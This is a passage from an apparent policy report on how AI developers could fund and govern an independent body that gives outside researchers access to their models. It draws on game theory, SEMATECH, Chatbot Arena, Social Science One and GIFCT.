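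These results rest on strong assumptions. The developers are identical, know all the payoffs, cannot pay each other to join and care only about their own gains. Each contributes fully or not at all. Each contribution adds the same benefit, although in practice researchers probably learn less from the sixth model in a study than from the second. The rule about closing the body matters most. If members expected the others to carry on at a loss, each would always gain 0.5 by leaving, and no coalition would be stable.

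### Shared reputation and other reasons to pay

A scandal at one developer may hurt the rest, which would give all of them an interest in each other's safety. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this effect in the American chemical industry. They took 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and tracked the share prices of other firms with chemical operations for five days after each one. The period includes the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. (They left Bhopal itself out of the 92.)

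An average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it. The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period. The effect on other firms became negligible after the industry launched a joint safety programme, Responsible Care. Lenox (2004) reports in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the firms behind the programme had hoped to improve the industry's reputation.

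Barnett and King found that an accident at a member firm did less harm to the rest of the industry than before, but that members were no better protected than non-members from accidents elsewhere. Each member was in effect paying to protect the rest of the industry. In the worked example, a shared reputation increases the 0.3 that goes to everyone, not the 0.2 that only the contributor gets. It gives a developer a good reason to want an access body, but no reason to pay for one unless the shared benefit passes 0.8, when a contribution would be worth making even if no other developer contributed. A bad enough scandal might raise the shared benefit that far.

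AI developers may also share less of a reputation than chemical firms did. The public could hardly tell one chemical plant from another, but people know ChatGPT and Claude by name and can switch between them. After a scandal at A, some of its customters might move to F. But firms with famous brands can also be hurt by each other's failures. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study of car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the firm making the recall. *Banks' Reputation Commons* applies the idea of a shared reputation to banking. How much reputation developers share probably depends on who is judging them, since a customer can punish one developer but a legislature usually writes rules for all of them.

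If the developers do share a reputation, an outsider can also destroy what the members paid for. Suppose F might release an unsafe model, causing a scandal that wipes out the whole shared benefit of the research. Three contributors expect 0.9 each in shared benefits and need 0.8 to break even after counting their private reports, so they would expect a loss if the chance of such a scandal were more than one in nine. Four contributors would not expect a loss unless the chance were more than one in three. Because of this risk, the first three may look for a fourth or decide not to start.

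An untested developer has a commercial advantage too. The research will produce public evidence of failures in the members' models but not in F's. A careless buyer could conclude that F's model is safer. Staying out would then be worth more to F than the table shows.

However, some developers may value contributing more than in the example. Taking part could help them recruit researchers who care about safety, give them a say in which questions the body studies, or let them learn of a flaw early. If these advantages were worth more than 0.7 in total, instead of 0.2, a developer would contribute regardless of what its rivals did. Influence over the research questions is the most doubtful advantage, because an access body must be independent of its funders to be credible.

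The AI Safety Fund raised too little money to show how much such advantages are worth. Chemical firms did join a programme that protected non-members just as much as members, which is unexpected on a strict reading of Olson, but Barnett and King do not explain why the firms joined.

### How the incentives could change

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They discuss a broader problem. A developer that spends time on safety may lose ground to one that doesn't, so all developers may do less safety work than they would like. Askell and her coauthors argue that companies and others can change the payoffs that cause this.

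Their method compares the expected value of cooperating with that of holding back, given how likely the others are to cooperate. In the worked example, suppose a developer thinks the other five will either all contribute, with probability p, or all refuse. It expects 1.0 × p − 0.5 × (1 − p) if it contributes and 1.5 × p if it holds back, so holding back is better by exactly 0.5 for every value of p. Trust alone therefore gives the developer no reason to contribute in this example, because it does better by holding back even if it is certain its rivals will pay.

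Askell and colleagues identify five things that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in this comparison. High trust raises p. Shared upside raises the 1.0 that each developer gets when all contribute, for example if the body studies problems that every member needs to solve. Low exposure reduces the loss of 0.5 from contributing alone, perhaps through refunds if too few others join. Low advantage reduces the 1.5 that a developer gets by exploiting the others. Shared downside lowers the 0 that each gets when nobody contributes, as a credible threat of strict regulation would.

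These changes can work together. Suppose large customers avoid a developer that stays out once the other five have joined, and it loses 0.8 as a result. Holding back then yields 0.7 instead of 1.5 when the others contribute, and contributing is the better choice whenever p is above 0.625. The decision now depends heavily on whether the developer trusts the others to contribute. Game theorists call the original situation a prisoner's dilemma and the new one a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will. Cooperation can still fail in a stag hunt, but reassuring the players may be enough to fix that.

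The paper recommends four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research and engineering problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety and ethical standards. An access body would be a form of both shared research and oversight. It could build some of the trust it needed to survive by showing each developer what its rivals had supplied. Askell and colleagues warn that developers can also lose trust in each other, since one that sees its rivals trust it less has reason to trust them less.

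The analysis suggests where to intervene but does not show that intervention works. It assumes that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage, which the authors accept may be false. They treat companies as interested only in profit, a worst case they consider unrealistic. They also concede that sorting companies into those that cooperate and those that do not is too simple. This last simplification is serious for an access body because developers that join can still decide how much to supply.

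### Joining but supplying little

A developer may also free-ride after signing the agreement, and this is harder to see than staying out. It may offer researchers last year's model, set usage limits too low for a serious experiment, or insist on publication terms that let it delay unfavorable findings.

In the worked example, a developer gains even more by joining and contributing little. Suppose five developers contribute fully and the sixth supplies only a tenth of its share, at a cost of 0.1. The sixth gets 1.5 from the others' contributions, 0.03 from its own and 0.2 from its private report, which leaves 1.63 after subtracting its cost. It would net 1.5 by staying out and 1.0 as a full member. If all six contribute only a tenth, each nets 0.28.

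A developer has some reason to supply a newer model, because a private report on an old one is worth less to it. But the other rewards of membership, such as favourable publicity or a comparison with rivals, may not lose value in the same way. Member-only benefits can therefore move the problem instead of solving it, by giving F a reason to join but no reason to supply anything useful afterwards.

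The body could deal with this by recording what each member actually provides.

| What a member may hold back | What the body could record |
|---|---|
| Its newest models | Days between a model's release to customers and its release to researchers |
| Usage | Share of the tokens in each approved project that the developer supplied, and how many days it took |
| Deeper access | Share of approved requests for reduced safeguards, fine-tuning or internals that it granted |
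| Staff time | Typical wait for an answer to a technical question |
| Freedom to publish | Days of delay it asked for, and findings it asked the body to remove |

Usage limits show why the body should compare the access a member supplies with what the research needs. The invented project on long conversations would need 200 million tokens a day to test one version of a model within the EU code's 20 business days. A member that allowed 20 million a day could call this generous, since few customers use so much, but the test would take 200 days, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

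Publishing each measure separately would be better than averaging them, because an average would hide some failures. A member could offer its newest model with unlimited use but refuse to reduce any safeguards, which would make the project impossible while still scoring well on two of the three measures. The body should also record requests that researchers dropped before applying, because researchers soon stop asking for what they expect a developer to refuse. To check that a member supplied the model its customers use, the body could buy ordinary access and compare the two models' answers to the same prompts.

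Measurement would require members to report more, and some would dispute the numbers. Deeper access is the hardest category to judge fairly, because a refusal on security grounds may be justified. A body could ask independent security specialists to review a sample of refusals, if the developers trusted them with the reasons.

### Remedies compared

The simplest remedy is a rule that nobody pays until enough developers have signed. If the scheme needs all six, each developer knows that refusing would end it. A developer that signs gains 1.0 if the others sign and pays nothing if they don't, so every developer does best to sign. The rule needs no outside money or special benefits, and it protects the first developer to sign from having to pay alone.

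The developers may not stick to the rule. If five sign and F refuses, the five would still net 0.7 each by going ahead. F knows this, so it can expect them to waive the rule, which would leave F with 1.5. The same reasoning applies at four members. The threat to abandon the scheme is believable only at three, because the remaining two would lose by going ahead. An agreement that made the minimum hard to change would help. A lower minimum, such as five out of six, would also help, because it would at least prevent a single developer from holding up the rest to extract better terms.

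Matching funds increase the amount of research each contribution buys. Suppose a government or foundation adds 1 for every 1 that a developer pays. If that doubles the research, a contribution of 1 is worth 0.6 to every developer, and the contributor still gets its report, worth 0.2. It receives 0.8 in total, which is less than the 1 it pays. Contributing is worthwhile regardless of what others do only if the match exceeds about 1.67 for every 1. With six developers each paying 1, the outside funder would pay more than 10 to the industry's 6, so most of the funding would be public or philanthropic. Refunding just over half of each developer's cost would also make contributing worthwhile, and would cost the funder only a little over 3 in total, but it would not pay for any extra research.

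Member-only benefits need no outside funder. They are the kind of separate reward that Olson thought large groups needed. A body could offer its members earlier reports, help with repairs or confidential comparisons with rivals. In the example, these benefits would have to be worth more than 0.5 on top of the existing private report. Smaller benefits could do harm. A benefit of 0.3 would let two contributors cover their costs, so the stable coalition would shrink from three members to two.

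The more valuable benefits are harder to justify withholding. Telling members about a dangerous flaw three months before anyone else gives developers a strong incentive to join, but it leaves F's customers exposed in the meantime. It may also create legal risk. Confidential comparisons and help with repairs seem to be better benefits to reserve for members, because withholding them from F does less harm to the public.

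Customers could instead make it expensive to stay out. If a bank, hospital group or government department bought only from developers that opened their models to the access body, F would have to weigh its saving against the contracts it lost. Large chemical firms are said to have used their power over suppliers to make them comply with that industry's joint programme, though Barnett and King caution that the evidence is a handful of anecdotes. Customers also have a free-rider problem, because a hospital that turns down the best model to support the scheme has to use a worse one, while every other buyer shares the benefit. Governments and very large buyers are the most likely to insist that developers take part.

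Insurers have a commercial reason to charge a developer less if membership predicts fewer claims. But they have to be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. After Bhopal, according to a trade press report that Barnett and King quote, underwriters became reluctant to cover chemical operations in general, including some that posed no danger to the public. A similar reaction among insurers of AI developers would hurt members as well as outsiders.

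Barnett and King say membership can signal quality only if joining is too costly for poor performers but worthwhile for good ones, someone credible checks compliance, and buyers can reward individual firms. An access body that admitted anyone who paid the fee would not screen out poor performers, and one that never checked what its members supplied would fail the compliance condition. An insurer would learn more from the record of each member's models, usage limits and refusals than from the membership list.

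## What large and small developers would pay and gain

In the worked example, the six developers were identical and none would pay for research alone. Real developers differ greatly in size. One with fifty times as many customers as another has much more to lose from a scandal, so it might find the research worth buying even if nobody else contributed. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out how members of unequal size share the cost of something that benefits them all. Their main case was NATO, where many observers thought the United States paid too large a share of the costs.

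### Why the largest member tends to pay more than its share

Each ally's forces help deter attacks on the others. Olson and Zeckhauser assume that a country keeps adding to its forces until another dollar of defence is worth no more to it than a dollar of anything else. A large country spends more than a small one before reaching that point because it has more to protect. Once the two form an alliance, the large country may already provide more defence than the small one would have bought for itself, so the small one stops paying.

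The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose developer A values research twice as highly as developer B. The first dollar that the access body spends brings A $3 of benefit and B $1.50, and the benefit of each further dollar falls steadily until it reaches zero at a budget of $30 million. Alone, A would spend $20 million, where another dollar brings it exactly $1, and B would spend $10 million. If both can use the results, A still spends $20 million and B spends nothing. A gets benefits worth $40 million and B gets benefits worth $20 million, so each comes out $20 million ahead. This budget is too small for the two of them together, because each further dollar up to about $23.3 million would bring them more than a dollar in combined benefit.

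A developer counts as "large" here if it values the research highly, whatever its revenue. A low-revenue developer that markets itself on safety may value the research more than a conglomerate for which AI is a side business.

The NATO figures fit the theory moderately well. In 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share, 7.7%. It was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, a national aim unconnected to NATO.

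A member that gets private benefits from its contribution, as Portugal did, has a reason to pay even when its allies already provide plenty. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore reach the odd conclusion that some mistrust can strengthen an alliance, because each ally keeps a larger army in case of a future quarrel. Their prediction that members contribute less as their allies contribute more can also fail in emergencies. Britain did not cut its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the United States mobilised. Developers might also keep up their contributions after a serious accident, though probably not for long.

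Fixed percentage shares can remove the problem. NATO members paid for common depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages. Relative to income, the smaller members paid more than the larger ones, and Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States. Smaller members had other reasons to pay, since the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the host countries' property. In the example, if A pays two-thirds of every dollar and B one-third, in line with what each gains, both want the budget to stop at $23.3 million. A good dues formula would therefore also lead members to want the right amount of research. The right shares are hard to find because each developer gains by understating how much it values the results.

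### What each type of developer gains and gives up

An access body needs models as well as money, so a developer's importance to it depends partly on how much researchers want to study its models.

| Developer | Main gain | Main cost | What researchers lose if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Comparison with rivals and less duplicated testing | Control over who tests its models and when they publish | The models that most of them want to study |
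| Small | Vetting and credibility that it could not afford alone | Engineering and legal work that is large relative to its revenue | One model, though perhaps an unusual one |
| Open-weight | Testing before release, and help with repairs | Money, computing credits and staff time | Little, because they can run its released models themselves |

A large developer already employs people who can vet evaluators and test models, so the body's vetting would save it less than it would save a small developer. It would also receive most of the requests and have to supply most of the credits and technical help. Its strongest reasons to join are the comparison with rivals and the fact that outsiders would trust the body's verdict more than its own.

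A small developer is in nearly the opposite position. A hospital that has never heard of E cannot easily tell whether E tests its models well, and an independent report might show this to every potential customer. But E has to build a secure connection to the body, review the contract and assign someone to answer researchers. Much of this work costs the same whether a company has 200 employees or 20,000. If nobody uses the connection for the first year, E may have spent most of its safety budget on an idle system.

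An open-weight developer has less to offer because its models' parameters are public. Researchers can fine-tune these models, remove their safeguards and read their activations without asking, although large models are expensive to run and licences may set conditions. A private report on a released model is worth less to the developer, who cannot recall the copies and can only fix the next version. The body could make membership more attractive by testing open-weight models before release, when the developer can still change them. In return, the developer could supply training documents and internal test results, which researchers cannot get from the parameters.

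These differences may weaken large developers' reasons to pay. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that small allies have the bargaining advantage because the large ally would lose most by carrying out a threat to withhold its forces. A large AI developer that left an access body would still have its own staff and its agreements with outside evaluators, so its threat to leave would be more believable than an American threat to disarm. Its departure would also remove a model that researchers badly wanted.

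### Three ways to split $30 million

Suppose the access body costs $30 million a year and has five members, now with different revenues. The table shows what each would pay under three rules, with the dues as a percentage of revenue in brackets. For the usage-based rule, suppose researchers direct 45% of their work to A, 45% to B, 5% to C, 3% to D and 2% to E.

| Developer and revenue | Equal dues | Revenue-based dues | Usage-based dues |
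|---|---|---|---|
| A, $50 billion | $6m (0.012%) | $15.5m (0.031%) | $13.5m (0.027%) |
| B, $40 billion | $6m (0.015%) | $12.4m (0.031%) | $13.5m (0.034%) |
| C, $5 billion | $6m (0.12%) | $1.6m (0.031%) | $1.5m (0.030%) |
| D, $1 billion | $6m (0.6%) | $0.3m (0.031%) | $0.9m (0.09%) |
| E, $0.5 billion | $6m (1.2%) | $0.2m (0.031%) | $0.6m (0.12%) |

Equal dues are simple and give every member the same standing, but D and E would object. E would pay a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as A. If D and E left, the other three would each owe $10 million. If C left too, A and B would each owe $15 million. They could easily afford it, but the body would then cover only two companies' models.

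Under revenue-based dues, A would complain that it pays a hundred times as much as E for the same published research. It might also dispute what counts as revenue. Suppose only $10 billion of A's $50 billion comes from AI and the rest from advertising. If the body counted only AI revenue, A's dues would fall to $5.3 million. B's would rise to $21.2 million if all of its revenue came from AI, and B would then complain instead. Companies also decide how to divide income between their products, so a narrow definition would encourage them to report AI income under other products.

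Usage-based dues seem fair because each developer pays in proportion to the work its models create. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, charges customers for the votes and prompts that their private evaluations use, according to Sacra, an investment research site. Those customers order their own tests, whereas at an access body, researchers would decide which models to study. A developer's bill could therefore rise because its model had just failed in public, and the developer could reduce the bill by making access slow and unpleasant. The body could avoid these problems by charging for the access that approved projects requested, even if the developer refused it, and by averaging the charge over three years.

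None of the three rules includes the cost of joining. Suppose building and maintaining a connection costs any developer $2 million a year. Under revenue-based dues, E's total cost would be about $2.2 million, most of it for the connection. That is 0.43% of E's revenue, compared with 0.035% for A. If the body paid for E's connection out of the common budget, A's dues would rise by only about $1 million. A and B might accept this if they wanted broad membership, but they would be paying to make a competitor look more trustworthy.

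### Votes that follow the money

A member that pays half the budget will probably want a large say in how the body spends it. If votes were proportional to revenue-based dues, A would have 52% of them and could decide everything alone. Capping A's votes would not change much, because A and B together pay 93% of the budget and would still outvote the rest if they agreed. With one vote per member, C, D and E could outvote A and B while paying less than 7% of the budget.

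Requiring a majority of both members and dues would prevent the small members from spending the large ones' money. It would also give A a veto, because the other four members together pay only 48% of the dues. Under usage-based dues, A would lose the veto, because B, C and D together would pay 53%.

Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies can trade money for influence. A country that gets the policy it wants values the alliance more and contributes more, while those that gave way contribute less. An access body that let its members make this trade over its research would lose its independence. Members could reasonably vote on the budget and on new members, but however much they pay, they should have no vote on proposals, researchers or publication.

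### SEMATECH's dues and departures

The American chip industry had to settle similar questions when 14 companies founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve manufacturing technology. The industry was then losing ground to Japanese producers. While the plan was still forming, Tech Monitor reported that the industry's trade association hoped for 20 to 30 members, each paying 1% of annual sales.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the formula that SEMATECH adopted. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The minimum raised the rate for firms with sales below $100 million, and the maximum lowered it for firms with sales above $1.5 billion. A firm with $50 million in sales would have paid 2%, and one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%.

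Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other smaller firms objected that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas. About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from members. For a small company, losing two good engineers may be harder than paying the dues. An access body that relied on members' staff would raise the same problem. Irwin and Klenow add that small members might have had little influence over the research anyway.

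Even so, the figures for AI developers look modest next to what many chip companies paid SEMATECH, whose standard rate was 1% of revenue. Equal dues would cost E a similar share, 1.2%. Chip makers could expect a direct return. Intel reportedly believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, while paying about $17 million a year. A report on a model's failures may also save its developer money, but the amount is much harder to estimate.

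Public money made the dues easier to accept. The US Defense Department paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year, and the U.S. Code's *Grants to Sematech* limited government support to half of the research costs. (The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, also combines government and industry money.) Funding did not directly determine board seats. According to *Federal Research*, a 1992 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the defence agency that oversaw the grants took part in the board without being a member. The 138 companies in an associated group of suppliers shared one voting seat.

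SEMATECH also tried member-only benefits. At first, equipment makers that developed products with its help could not sell them to non-members for a year. Non-members and the equipment makers protested, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their departure in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. The three companies blamed SEMATECH's shift from developing its own manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers, rather than the loss of their advantage over non-members. Annual spending on projects with equipment makers had grown from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. Members of an access body could also leave if its research moved away from the problems they had joined to solve.

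Irwin and Klenow then asked whether SEMATECH had made its members spend more on research. Total spending might rise if SEMATECH helped members commit to research that benefits the whole industry, but it should fall if members could share work that each had been doing separately. They compared 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for earlier research spending, firms' ages, lasting differences between firms and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they estimate that members spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH, which supports the sharing explanation.

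This estimate is limited because only six of the 14 members were in the sample, and because the method compares members with non-members, which SEMATECH may also have affected. When the economists asked all 14 members directly, five replied. Three said membership had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), also dispute the interpretation. Companies that jointly commit to research can spend less in total if its benefits to others are small, so a fall in spending does not rule out commitment. Sharing early work might also make further projects worthwhile and raise spending. They report that after the public subsidy ended in 1996, members kept funding SEMATECH and contributed more than before. This is good evidence that members found it useful, but it does not show that they would have started without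 the subsidy.

Savings from shared testing would appeal strongly to AI developers, especially those that already spend heavily on testing, but they could also harm safety. Nothing would be lost if a developer stopped running a test that outsiders now ran better, but the total amount of useful research could fall if it cut its safety staff because the access body had found nothing alarming. The body could track such cuts by asking members to report what they spend on their own testing before and after they join.

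### Unequal use of Chatbot Arena

A shared service can also favour large developers because they use it more. On Arena's public site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that developers like to advertise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected contests from the site in early 2025 to find models that developers were testing under false names before release.

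The researchers found 27 such variants from Meta and ten from Google. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can raise its score through luck alone. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. But each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the example shows how noisy the scores are more than how much a developer can gain by cheating. The paper's simulation is even weaker evidence, because one passage puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants and another puts it at about 50 points for 20.

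Large developers also received more data. The paper estimates that OpenAI got 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. Developers that connected through their own servers received every prompt users sent to their models, while those whose models ran on someone else's servers could often request only 20% of the data. The fixed cost of integration matters here too, because a company that cannot build the connection gets less data.

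Singh and colleagues tested whether the data was valuable by training three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. On a set of Arena-style questions, the version trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons with a Meta model, while the version that got 70% of its training data from the site won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve, which suggests that the model had learned to do well on Arena's kind of question.

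The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the ranking. Arena replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that large ones submit more because they build more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It calculated that testing 50 variants raises a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It also objected that the training experiment used 500 fixed questions, judged by an AI model rather than by real users' votes.

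Arena put open models' share of the contests at 40.9% and accused the researchers of undercounting them. Much of that disagreement is about labels, because the paper counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight models, and together they make up 38.6%. The two sides agree that large developers tested more variants overall, though Cohere's nine tests show that a smaller company could use the service heavily once it knew how. They disagree about how much the extra testing distorts the ranking, and the evidence does not settle the question.

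Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, states openly that every developer may test several variants. Arena marks scores from before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it keeps a public list of retired models. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, although Singh and colleagues had suggested one, such as three at a time. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena reports the model's test results only to that developer.

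An access body that offered private tests to its members would face the same imbalance, because A has more models to test than E and more staff to use the results. Each member's dues could cover the same small number of private tests, and the body could charge for any more, as Arena does for private evaluations. LMArena promised flexible prices for open-weight developers and non-profits when it announced that service in *New Product*. Charging by use works better here than for outside research, because the developer orders the test and can decide whether it is worth the price.

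## What became of earlier data-sharing consortia

SEMATECH's members pooled money and engineers, and Arena's customers supply models they want the public to notice. An access body would instead ask developers for material that could embarrass them or help a rival. Companies outside AI have handed over such material in four schemes, which covered Facebook's figures on what its users read, social media companies' records of terrorist posts, drug companies' trial data and airlines' flight data. All four schemes still exist in some form, but outsiders have learned far more from some than from others.

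### Social Science One

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, launched Social Science One in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook's data on elections and democracy. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) explains that privacy, trade secrets and political sensitivity often keep companies' data away from scholars. To address this, King and Persily gave each task to a different party. Eight foundations, including Hewlett, Knight, Sloan and Charles Koch, paid for research grants. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, organised the review of proposals, and Facebook supplied the data. *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily* (Persily, 2022), given to a US Senate subcommittee, states that Facebook had no part in approving researchers or projects. The company also gave up the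 right to review papers before publication. These terms are close to those the AI Evaluator Forum requests from AI developers in its letter.

In July 2018 Facebook promised a dataset of web links that people had shared on its platform, with figures on the kinds of users who viewed, shared and reacted to each one. The programme chose 83 scholars to study it. King and Persily recall in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected the data to take about two months to prepare, but it took twenty.

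Arguments about privacy took up most of that time. Within weeks of the launch, a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained to American and European regulators that the project would break EU data protection law and Facebook's 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The complaint came just after a scandal broke over an academic who had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle the resulting case. King and Persily thought Facebook was reading the law too strictly, but they acknowledged that Facebook, not they, would have to pay any further fine. Facebook also lacked the systems to share data safely on this scale, and dozens of its employees had to build them.

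The two sides settled on differential privacy, a set of techniques that add random errors to figures so that nobody can work out what one person did. If 50,000 people nationwide clicked on a link, adding a random number between −20 and 20 hardly changes the count, but it makes a count of 12 people in a small town almost meaningless. Facebook's data already combined users into large groups and left out links with few public shares, so King and Persily considered the added errors legally unnecessary. They accepted the errors after more than a year of discussion, then developed statistical methods and free software to correct the resulting bias.

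In August 2019 the foundations told the Council that researchers had received only part of the data they had been led to expect, and that some could not finish their projects. They recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver by 30 September, according to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019). The Council paused its reviews but promised to pay existing grants in full. By then Facebook had built a more limited dataset, which Social Science One described as covering about 32 million links. It showed how often people had shared each link publicly, but not who had seen it. The foundations decided not to extend their support, and the Hewlett Foundation said that the original project would end that year. In December Social Science One's leaders complained in their *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee*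 (2019) that Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access".

The foundations had little power over Facebook. Their grants went to researchers, so withdrawing them caused the company some embarrassment but cost it no money. A charity-funded access body would have the same problem with a developer that supplied too little. Charging the developer dues would not solve the problem, because a reluctant member would hardly mind if the body closed and the dues ended.

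Facebook released the promised dataset in February 2020, after the foundations had left. It covered 38 million links and contained more than 10 trillion figures. The company gave it to 60 researchers at 30 universities, according to *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact* (Nayak, 2020).

In September 2021 Facebook announced that its American figures were badly incomplete. They left out everyone whose political leanings the company could not detect. Persily puts the missing group at about a third of the US population, while *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) puts it at roughly half of Facebook's American users. Both figures could be right, since not every American uses Facebook. The company supplied corrected data within a month, but some researchers had already published papers using the faulty data.

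Allen, Mobius and colleagues were among them, and they repeated their analysis with the corrected data. They had compared Facebook's dataset with a separate, representative sample of people's web use, in which 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in December 2018 went to fake news. The share was 10% in Facebook's original dataset and 7% in the corrected one. The remaining gap arose because the dataset included only links with at least 100 public shares. Fake news that people view is more likely to be shared publicly than other links, so this rule excluded much of the other material. The omission in the original dataset had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests an accident rather than an attempt to mislead.

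The researchers could measure this distortion because they had data from another source. An access body would have no second source for a model without safeguards, so an error there would be harder to detect.

The dataset later grew to about 57 million links. More than 90 universities signed Facebook's contract, which the company would negotiate only where a term was illegal locally, according to Social Science One's *Request for Proposals*. Approved researchers work on a Facebook server with no internet connection instead of receiving a copy of the data. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* (2025) says that Social Science One still takes applications, but the data stop at the end of October 2022, so new applicants can study the 2020 US election but not the 2024 one.

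No other platform seems to have supplied user data through Social Science One. Social Science One's *Partnerships* lists Microsoft as a partner, but their joint work is on privacy software. In 2022 Persily knew of no similar effort by Google or TikTok, while Twitter had its own arrangements with academics. Facebook therefore did the work and took the legal risk alone, and it received most of the bad publicity. TikTok had promised no data, so it could not be criticized for delivering it late. An AI developer that opened its models before its rivals did could end up in the same position as Facebook.

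Persily concluded that companies will always think the drawbacks of giving access outweigh the benefits unless the law pushes them to provide it. EU law now does so for large platforms, and Meta acknowledges that it must give certain data to researchers vetted by a public regulator. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since drug companies have opened trial data to outsiders, though they too can refuse requests. It fits Facebook better, because the research was about whether the company's own product harmed democracy. Research on weaknesses in AI models is just as likely to produce findings the supplier dislikes.

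### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and it later became an independent non-profit. Its best-known tool is a shared database of hashes. A hash is a short code, computed from an image or video, that can be used to identify it. When one company identifies a terrorist video, it can add the hash to the database, and other members can check their services for the same video without needing a copy of it.

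Extremists use many platforms at once, so a company's removals achieve less if copies stay up elsewhere. GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech* cites this as a reason to recruit a variety of companies, not just big ones. GIFCT had 27 members when it wrote its *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025). Seven more joined in 2025, the most in any year, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). They included TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic. Anthropic's decision shows that an AI developer will join a safety body alongside competitors, but membership does not require it to open its models to outside researchers.

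GIFCT is funded by its members. Each founding company still on the board keeps its seat, while all the other members together elect up to two representatives a year. GIFCT's *Governance* names Discord and Twitch as the elected members for 2026. GIFCT added the elected seats only recently, following a recommendation in an early review of its effects on human rights (GIFCT, 2026). An access body that gave its founders permanent seats might attract them more easily, but it would have more trouble dealing with a founder that stopped cooperating.

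X, formerly Twitter, was still on GIFCT's board when the group published its report on 2023, although Elon Musk had bought the company in 2022 and cut its moderation staff. In August 2024 other members believed that X's place on the board was damaging the group's credibility, according to BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*, which cites The Sunday Times. One concern was material on X from the Palestinian militant group Hamas. X has since left the board, and GIFCT's description of its founding companies now names only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube.

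New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* doubts that a body funded by its members and run by employees of its founders would challenge those companies. The newsletter also points out that the database only identifies known posts and cannot make a company act on them. A platform could therefore cite its membership as proof that it takes terrorism seriously while doing little about the matches. An access body would face the same problem with a developer that joined but supplied little.

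Members do get services that outsiders lack. In 2025 GIFCT opened an online portal for them with guides and intelligence briefings. It also coordinates their response when an attack has an online component, such as a video the attacker posted. It did this seven times in 2024, according to its *Our Impact in 2024*, and 14 times in 2025. These services are most valuable to small platforms that cannot afford a large counter-terrorism team.

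Outside researchers mainly see summaries. GIFCT's report for 2024 (GIFCT, 2025) describes the database's contents and how members classify them. GIFCT's academic network published 120 articles and held events in 2025, and 178 people from 40 countries took part in its working groups. None of this shows whether the companies classified a particular post correctly. If one of them mistook a news report for propaganda, a researcher who saw only the hash could not detect the error, because a hash does not show what the post contained. The mistake could spread to every platform that relied on the database.

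GIFCT has therefore lasted mainly as a service for its members, much like the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange.

### ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and Vivli

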